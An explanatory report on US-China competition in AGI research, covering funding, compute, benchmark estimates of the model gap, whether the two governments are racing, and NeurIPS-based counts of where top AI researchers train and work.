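# China, the United States and AGI research: competition, collaboration and the distribution of talent

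## What is AGI research, and who does it in the two countries?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. AGI research, the effort to build it, currently means training increasingly capable general-purpose models and finding methods for improving the next ones. Most of these are large language models, which read and write text and code. Organisations in the United States and China do most of the work at the frontier, meaning at or near the best current capability. The two governments treat each other as rivals, but researchers at these organisations often trained at the same universities and read the same papers, and many Chinese companies publish models that anyone, including Americans, can download and build on.

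People who use the term AGI disagree about what qualifies. The best-known definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposes a graded scale. "Competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, want an agent that acts in a physical and social world, sets its own tasks and learns from little data. Zhu doubts that enlarging language models will produce one.

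Whether one country is ahead depends on how AGI is defined. OpenAI's definition gives more weight to long jobs that a model finishes without supervision than to exam questions. The DeepMind scale counts breadth, and current models are uneven. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly about half the time, compared with 90 per cent for people. For Zhu's colleagues, the contest is partly about robots. China installed 54.4 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Stanford survey. But factory robots are far from being general agents, and robots still succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks, so neither country is close to AGI by that definition.

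### The four inputs

Laboratories in both countries rely on researchers, computing power, data and published methods. Researchers invent changes to how models learn and judge which experiments are worth running. Many thousands of specialised chips provide the computing power to train models and to run the experiments that precede training. The models learn from data such as text, code and, increasingly, reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks whose results are checked automatically. Published papers, code and downloadable models let one group build on another's work.

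The inputs are also linked, so a laboratory short of chips may end up short of researchers too. In an interview for CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, Kelvin Sun, co-founder of a company that tracks AI talent, said top researchers weigh three things: pay, computing power and research freedom. He said pay attracts them, and computing power and impact keep them.

### The two research systems

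Five companies dominate AGI research in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups and rely on outside investment as well as sales. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to businesses that can fund research from advertising profits, and xAI is Elon Musk's company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists its systems under both the United States and the United Kingdom.

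Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, gives a rough ranking of the companies. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Alibaba's best scored 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424, while Meta's had stalled at 1,335. Universities hardly appear in such rankings, because companies produced more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Academic groups train the researchers and publish ideas that cost less to test.

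China's leading developers are either large technology companies or much younger, smaller firms. The large companies, Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent, have their own cloud services and hundreds of millions of users. The smaller firms include DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models that were among the most advanced in China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. But Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, counts more than 1,100 large language models in the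 Chinese market and thinks a price war could keep the industry unprofitable until 2030, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

Chinese universities and state-backed institutes work alongside these companies. Epoch AI lists Tsinghua as a co-developer of Zhipu's GLM models, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence pursues Zhu's programme. The gap between the two countries in highly cited research has narrowed. According to Stanford figures reproduced by Fudan University, the number of American papers among the hundred most cited in AI fell from 64 to 46 between 2021 and 2024, while the number of Chinese papers rose from 33 to 41.

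The two systems differ most clearly in funding. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Those figures exclude Chinese government guidance funds, which are state investment vehicles that take stakes in favoured industries. Fudan University cites an estimate that these funds put about $184 billion into AI between 2000 and 2023. Including them narrows the gap, but their total over those 24 years is still smaller than American private investment in 2025 alone.

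China's six leading AI companies also have lower sales, together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript of December 2026. Some Chinese companies do have money. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* noted in August 2026 that Zhipu had reportedly reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, and DeepSeek has raised billions. Chinese laboratories are even shorter of computing power than of money, partly because of US export controls on advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this estimate.

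The leading laboratories in both countries are companies that compete for customers, but the state's role differs. The Chinese government invests, sets industrial priorities and funds its own institutes. The US government provides little of the capital, but it tests models through CAISI and restricts what China can buy. According to the Fudan commentary, American capital concentrates on a few frontier laboratories, while Chinese policy spreads resources across applications and manufacturing. Founders and researchers whom CNA interviewed in June 2026 similarly said that the United States is more attractive to people who want to build frontier models, and China to those who want to build hardware and sell products.

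Chinese and American companies also differ in openness, though less than people often claim. Most Chinese companies release their best systems as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, whereas the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the trained parameters private. But OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, and Alibaba kept the parameters of Qwen3-Max private the following month. The highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March 2026, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored above the best open-weight model of any country, so it must also have been closed. Open weights also do not reveal how a developer made a model. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the Stanford survey, 80 came without training code and only four were fully open source.

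### How far apart are the best models?

Published estimates from 2026 range from near parity to a lag of nine months. Some of the spread comes from real changes during the year, but more of it comes from differences in what each evaluator counts.

The survey by Stanford HAI is the usual source for the claim that the gap has closed. In March 2026 the top American model on Arena, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points or 2.7 per cent. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had come within five points. The percentage means little because the zero on this kind of scale is arbitrary. Adding a thousand points to every model's score would shrink the percentage without changing any predicted vote. On the standard Elo formula, borrowed from chess, a 39-point lead implies that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. That margin is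 small, and it reflects how much people like the answers to the questions they happen to ask. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their standing by adapting models to the platform.

A more recent figure also suggests near-parity. On 5 October 2026 Lea put the gap at 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The Business Times also reported that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, which doesn't fit well with the idea that China has many models at the top.

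Other evaluators measure the gap by how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. This measure is easier to understand but harder to compute, because performance improves in jumps as new models are released, and American and Chinese models seldom have matching scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 lists three ways to estimate the lag. One can date it from the nearest American model that scores above the Chinese one, from the nearest that scores below it, or from smooth lines through both countries' results. The first two methods err in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers the third.

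Epoch AI has the longest series comparing Chinese and American models. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The average uses model data through December 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, released that month, scored 144.6, while OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 146.8. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the lag between any single pair of models is less reliable than the average.

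In a newer estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Both categories can include models from either country, so this is not a comparison of countries, though it is often mistaken for one. But when the best open-weight model is Chinese, as Zhipu's GLM-5 was on Arena in March, China's lag cannot be longer than the open-weight lag on the same index, because China's best model is at least as good as its best open-weight model. That would make China's lag in early 2026 shorter than its seven-month average.

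CAISI, by contrast, found a clear American lead when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a model from educational testing, in which a system with capability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ. After rescaling, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 roughly twelve times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied about two.

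The difference between the estimates of two months and eight may reflect the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one competition-mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100. The scores were 44 and 78 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, and 46 and 79 on a largely private set of abstract puzzles. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to tests they have seen, and the gap was much wider on the two tests that are unpublished or largely private. CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the outcome, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to rule out errors in its own set-up.

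Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared better with American models in coding than in cyberattacks. When it was released in July 2026, it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a screen. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the American lead was almost gone. A week later, two government institutes, one British and one American, published the results of a joint test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated break-in to a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for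 the best American models.

These were preliminary tests in one domain, and the evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. But breaking into a network over 32 steps is much closer to autonomous work than drawing a web page is, so the results are more relevant to AGI as OpenAI defines it. The Decoder reported that an earlier UK AISI analysis of cyber tasks had put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. That estimate also covers only open models and cyber skills.

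Estimates from the last weeks of 2026 still point to an American lead. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. In December, 80,000 Hours estimated the gap at six and a half months and ChinaTalk at six to seven. ChinaTalk's essay argues that such figures may be too low because they are based on public release dates, and Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The essay suggests adding about two months to the American lead to account for this, but that figure is a personal guess, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models.

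## Are China and the United States racing to build AGI?

In the strict sense, a race requires that both sides pursue the same goal, that each adjusts its effort to the other's progress, and that finishing first brings a large and lasting advantage. Ordinary competition requires none of this. Carmakers in two countries, for example, compete for customers every year without expecting anyone to win permanently. Chinese models can therefore trail American ones by half a year without the two countries being in a race.

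The answer also differs between companies and governments. On the evidence at the end of 2026, leading laboratories in both countries openly aim to build AGI. The two governments compete hard over chips and industry, but neither consistently acts as if reaching AGI first were its overriding aim. It is still uncertain whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

### What the governments say they want

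The American government says it is in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In mid-September 2026, amid public warnings that AI could end humanity, Trump posted, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so", according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). CBS News reported later that month that he had refused to put "brakes" on AI.

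None of these statements makes AGI the goal. The Biden administration came closer to doing so. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, some of its key members grew concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, and the idea spread in Washington that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American chips and models dominant around the world. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, but its recommendation was not government policy.

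China's plans are harder to interpret. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), a brief for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, collects the relevant wording in Chinese and English. The national AI plan of 2017 lists mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence" among its research topics. In 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including robots and brain-inspired systems. Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025. Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus plan, which sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

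Johnson thinks AI Plus committed the central government to AGI, but none of the passages he quotes from it contains the Chinese term for AGI. They concern scientific models, software agents, "AI-native enterprises" and an "intelligent economy". He also treats Xi Jinping's 2018 speech to the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, as an early sign of the same ambition, though he acknowledges that Xi did not use the term. The explicit references come mostly from cities, provinces and research institutes, and even they can use the term loosely. In 2023, more than 120 companies attended a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence". Nobody has built AGI, so they were presumably applying existing general-purpose models.

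Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, reached the opposite conclusion in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He said Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. Wang Jian, a computer scientist and political adviser, gave a similar account in China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026). He said China looks beyond the technology itself to how it contributes to social progress, which in turn improves the technology. China Daily is a state newspaper, so this account partly reflects how Beijing wants to be seen. The same caution applies to Xi's statement in July 2026, reported by Fortune (2026), that AI should not be a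 "solo performance" by one country.

At least one prominent Chinese scientist has asked the state to race to build AGI. In March 2023 Song-Chun Zhu, the head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China give AGI the same status as "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the crash programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology and called it an "ace in the hole" for whichever country built it first. A year later, according to Global Times, he was still speaking of a "crucial technological race" and said that training talent was the key to winning it.

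Zhu submitted his proposal for a national AGI effort to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but does not make policy. He wanted such an effort because he thought China lacked one. He also stood to gain, since it would probably fund the institute he runs. He does not want to copy the Americans. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he called for independence of thought and a strategy of "playing Go", which he explained as attending to the overall position rather than isolated victories.

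### What the companies want, and what the state pays for

Chinese companies sound much more like their American rivals. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Zhipu plans to fund its AGI research with the proceeds of its stock-market listing. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has called for a long-term AGI organisation at the company. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, as saying in 2025 that AGI is certain and that the ultimate goal is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

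Wu may be unusual in looking that far. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blog post on the Chinese debate, gives its author's impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Some of these companies, however, talk openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Chinese companies therefore largely meet the first condition, although their leaders may not all mean the same thing by AGI.

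The Chinese state is investing more in robots and chips than in AGI. Chan reports that robots and other "embodied" AI are among the main targets of a new $138 billion national venture fund. He describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing plans up to 500 billion yuan (€60 billion) in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign in 2025 of a comparable state investment in AGI.

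Beijing's treatment of foreign chips reveals more about whether it is racing to build AGI than its chip subsidies do, since subsidised chips could be used for AGI research or for quality control in factories. When the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, Xi's reaction was "not exactly jubilant", according to MERICS. China settled on controlled use of foreign chips while domestic makers catch up. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of getting such chips as "huge, really huge". So the companies want the best chips now, while the government is willing to accept slower progress in return for independence. It would probably choose differently if it believed AGI was close and decisive.

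The American decision to sell the chips is equally hard to reconcile with a race, because a government set on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to sell its rival the input that rival most lacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the decision as evidence that Washington has not consistently acted as though it were racing either.

### Does each side respond to the other?

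American AI policy has responded to China for years. Transformer traces the concern to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the United States introduced broad export controls on chips in October 2022. Biden's senior officials later told Axios that they had calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

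China responded to the controls, though people disagree about how much. Chan argues that two waves of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, pushed China's semiconductor programme "into high gear". Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that these programmes have achieved little. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips will provide only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. But Chan agrees that the programmes are old, and claims that China tried harder after the controls. Low output doesn't refute that claim, and the second condition depends on effort.

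Even so, China's chip drive is a response to being cut off from a supply, which is different from working harder on AGI because an American laboratory has made a breakthrough. There are some signs of that too. Zhu said in 2023 that many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable six months earlier, before ChatGPT changed the public's view. He warned that the gap with the United States might widen and asked for national plans for research, industry and funding. At the same meetings, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, proposed that China build its own "Microsoft + OpenAI" partnership.

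In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed, according to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. That week a senior Chinese official described AI as the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, Mint reported. Engineers at Chinese laboratories said they were still months behind, and some thought an existential threat was a distant concern. American worries did not change their aim of catching up. But this was a small test of how China responds to American caution, because Amodei had only made a proposal and there was no American slowdown yet for Beijing to match or exploit.

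American companies may be responding mainly to each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that US companies are racing one another to AGI and using the threat of Chinese AGI to justify it. The spending figures in Chan's testimony fit this view. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than the $53 billion that Alibaba plans to invest over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. They could stay ahead of Alibaba with far less, so rivalry with one another and the hope of profit better explain the spending. Chinese progress does influence them in other ways. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, Chinese open-weight models led OpenAI and other companies to change their policies on open models.

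### What would finishing first be worth?

The belief that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage depends on a forecast that AGI will come soon, that capabilities will then jump, and that the leader will gain so much power so quickly that nobody can catch up. The case is weaker without the jump, because Chinese models have lately matched American ones after about half a year. An American company that reached AGI first might therefore have it to itself for only a few months.

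How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. If the amount of useful work that AI systems can do doubles every twelve months, a leader seven months ahead has systems that can do about 1.5 times (2^(7/12)) as much as the follower's. If AI speeds up AI research until the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead means about 11 times (2^(7/2)) as much. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a lag that stays the same in months can become a large gap in ability. The lag could also shrink if the follower copies the leader's methods or automates its own research.

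Anthropic expects China's lag to grow. It argues that a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find more ways to improve its models, which then help build their successors and widen the lead further. It wants the United States to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, which it thinks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would gain from both measures, which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it. The claim that models will widen the lead by helping to build their successors has the least evidence, because nobody has yet observed AI research running largely without people.

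Anthropic writes of a "race for compute" but warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won. It expects a continuing contest, in which a country with slightly weaker models could still get ahead by putting them to use faster. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise considers how either country might gain or lose power as AGI arrives.

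A short lead could still be valuable. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its Mythos Preview model, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. That is a good reason to want to be first, but the advantage lasts only until others have similar models or have fixed their software.

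Few people in Beijing seem to believe that building AGI first would bring a decisive advantage. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was imminent and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. That would explain why the government didn't hurry, but it could change course quickly if its advisers changed their minds.

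### Three readings of the evidence

Johnson argues that China is in a race to build AGI. In his view, Beijing treats frontier research and the use of AI across the economy as parts of one strategy, in which use brings revenue and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs bring control over the technology. This explains why a government that talks mostly about factories also supports an AGI institute in its capital, and why Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. But the argument is hard to test, because if building robots and subsidising hospital software both count as steps towards AGI, almost any AI policy would confirm it. The argument also fits poorly with Beijing's caution about American chips.

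Chan sees China as running several other races, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. The evidence for this is more direct. Developers download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Gregory Kulacki makes a related case in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* and adds that Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they learn.

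Chan's reading fits the Chinese state better than DeepSeek or Zhipu. It also leaves open whether China chose these priorities or had to accept them, since Chan attributes them partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and capital. A laboratory that works on efficiency because it has too few chips may still be trying to reach AGI, and might change its priorities once it had more.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that talk of a race has created much of the race. His *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) says the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Transformer's history, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, shows who benefited from such talk. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, when Facebook faced regulation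 over a privacy scandal. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. OpenAI has argued that copyright rules would hurt the United States in the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz citing China as a reason to avoid European-style regulation.

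This evidence explains why the story spread in Washington, but people can benefit from telling a story that is true. Transformer accepts that some of the people who tell it are sincere. The story also served more than one policy, since the Biden administration used it to justify export controls and the Trump administration used it to justify deregulation. The word "almost" in Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion also covers significant exceptions. Zhu was calling for an AGI race in 2023, in Chinese and to a Chinese audience, and like Wang he pointed to the rival's progress to win government support.

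Johnson's October 2025 brief works as a reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh, although it is aimed more generally at the view that Chinese policy puts AI applications first. Anthropic's May 2026 paper, which argues that statements from Beijing and Washington describe a strategic competition, also works as a reply. Neither shows that the Chinese government has put AGI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh's critics are more convincing on the broader rivalry over technology, which plainly exists and which he and Loke accept.

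The belief that the two countries are racing could also help start a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. If so, calmer language should help, and by November 2026 some of the language had changed. Wang, by then at Meta, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and urged the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though, as jacquesthibs points out, it did not call for slowing down. A few days later, just after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short official record of the meeting gave little further detail about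 the guardrails.

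## Where do leading AI researchers train and work?

More leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States, at least among those who publish at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025 and found 41 per cent working in China and 34 per cent in the United States. Three years earlier, the United States had led by 46 per cent to 27.

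The best American models were still about half a year ahead at that point, so China's lead in researchers has not given it a lead in models. This is partly because Chinese laboratories are short of computing power. But the conference counts also cover universities much better than they cover the companies that build frontier models, so China's lead among the people who matter most for AGI may be smaller than 41 to 34, or may not exist.

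### How the studies count people

The main studies start with the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference with an acceptance rate of about 25% in 2022. They record the countries where each author earned a first degree, attended graduate school and currently works. They use the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

The method goes back to *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) by MacroPolo, the in-house think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Ma, its former managing director, continued the series at Carnegie China.

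A researcher might take her first degree in Beijing and her doctorate in Pittsburgh, then work for Google in California. She would be Chinese by origin and American by graduate school and workplace. If she moved to Tencent's California office, she would still work in the United States but for a company based in China, and studies differ on whether they report the location of the workplace or of the employer's headquarters. If she then returned to Beijing, she would count as a Chinese researcher whom China had retained, the same as someone who had never left.

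First degrees are only a rough guide to nationality. TMTPost's *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* names five people of Chinese descent among the 12 founding members of xAI. One of them, Guodong Zhang, went to Zhejiang University and would count as Chinese in these studies. Another, Greg Yang, comes from Hunan but studied at Harvard, so he would count as American.

MacroPolo counted doctoral students as working in the country where they studied, and Carnegie China kept this method. The choice affects China's figures more than the West's. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese account of an analysis by The Economist, cites data from the company Digital Science showing that 47 per cent of China's leading AI researchers are still students, compared with 30 per cent in the West. Many of the people counted as working in China have therefore not yet chosen where to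 take a job.

### The counts since 2019

| NeurIPS conference | Study | Authors traced | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | MacroPolo | 675 | 59% | 11% |
| 2022 | MacroPolo | 867 | 42% | 28% |
| 2022 | Carnegie Endowment | 3,153 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 10,280 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The 2019 row classifies researchers by their employer's headquarters, so a researcher at an American company's laboratory in Beijing is counted under the United States. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that 37 per cent of Chinese-origin authors worked for institutions headquartered in China, while 34 per cent were located there. Since Chinese-origin authors made up 29 per cent of the total, the choice of method changes China's share by about one point.

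The two studies of the 2022 conference put the American share at 42 per cent (MacroPolo) and 46.4 per cent (Carnegie China), and chance could explain the whole difference. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes a random sample of 186 papers with 867 authors and gives a margin of error of 7 per cent. The usual formula, 0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size, gives a margin of 3.3 points for 867 independent people and 7.2 for 186. The wider margin is more realistic because co-authors often work in the same department, so a paper with five authors provides much less information than five people sampled separately. With that margin, MacroPolo's estimate ranges from 35 to 49 per cent, which includes Carnegie China's figure.

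The two teams also collected researchers' career histories differently. MacroPolo's staff searched LinkedIn and personal websites by hand. Carnegie China used OpenReview, the platform that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own histories. It processed these with AI coding tools and had people check the results, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The Carnegie sample leaves out authors without complete profiles, whereas a search by hand might have found a missing degree elsewhere.

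Because of these differences, MacroPolo's 2022 figures and Carnegie China's 2025 figures should not be treated as one series. In MacroPolo's data, Chinese graduates made up 38 per cent of top researchers in American organisations in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Carnegie China's counts put the share at about 36 per cent in 2025. Comparing the two would suggest a small decline, but within Carnegie China's own series the share rose by four points, from about 32 per cent.

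The Economist's March 2026 analysis is a useful check because it used a different sample of more than 4,000 authors from the 2025 conference. It found that 37 per cent of top researchers were in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, and that 51 per cent of authors had started out there. Carnegie China's figures are 41 and 57 per cent. Both analyses show a large gain for China since 2019, but their figures differ by four to six points, so a change of two or three points may not mean much.

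The total behind these shares grew from 9,617 NeurIPS authors in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. If the authors whom Carnegie China could not trace resemble the rest, the number in the United States nearly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. Some of this growth may reflect a less exclusive conference rather than more elite researchers, since NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022.

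### Where China's gain came from

China's share of the world's leading AI researchers can rise because its universities train a larger proportion of them, or because more of those graduates work in China. If *o* is the share of all authors who took their first degree in China, and *s* is the share of those graduates who work there, then *o* × *s* is the share of all authors who both took their first degree and work in China. That group included 97 per cent of the authors working in China in 2025.

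Both *o* and *s* rose by similar amounts. 세계일보's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a South Korean newspaper report with detailed figures from the Carnegie study, puts *o* at 46.3 per cent in 2022 and 57.4 per cent in 2025, and *s* at 56.6 and 68.7 per cent. Their product rose from 26.2 to 39.4 per cent, a gain of 13.2 points. The gain would have been 6.3 points if only *o* had changed, and 5.6 if only *s* had changed. The other 1.3 points arise because a larger group of graduates was also more likely to stay. Splitting those points equally attributes about half the gain to training (7.0 points) and half to retention (6.3 points).

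American visa rules can influence where Chinese graduates go, but they have little effect on how many researchers Chinese universities train. Even if the United States had been much more welcoming, it could therefore have prevented only about half of China's gain.

China has added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes since 2018, Ma told the New York Times in an article republished as WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S.* Students who entered the first of these would have graduated around 2022, in time to publish as doctoral students in 2025. But MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that the Chinese-origin share had already risen from 29 to 47 per cent between 2019 and 2022, too early for the new programmes to have contributed much. An older and broader expansion of training must explain that rise. China awarded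 about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma in the Washington Post.
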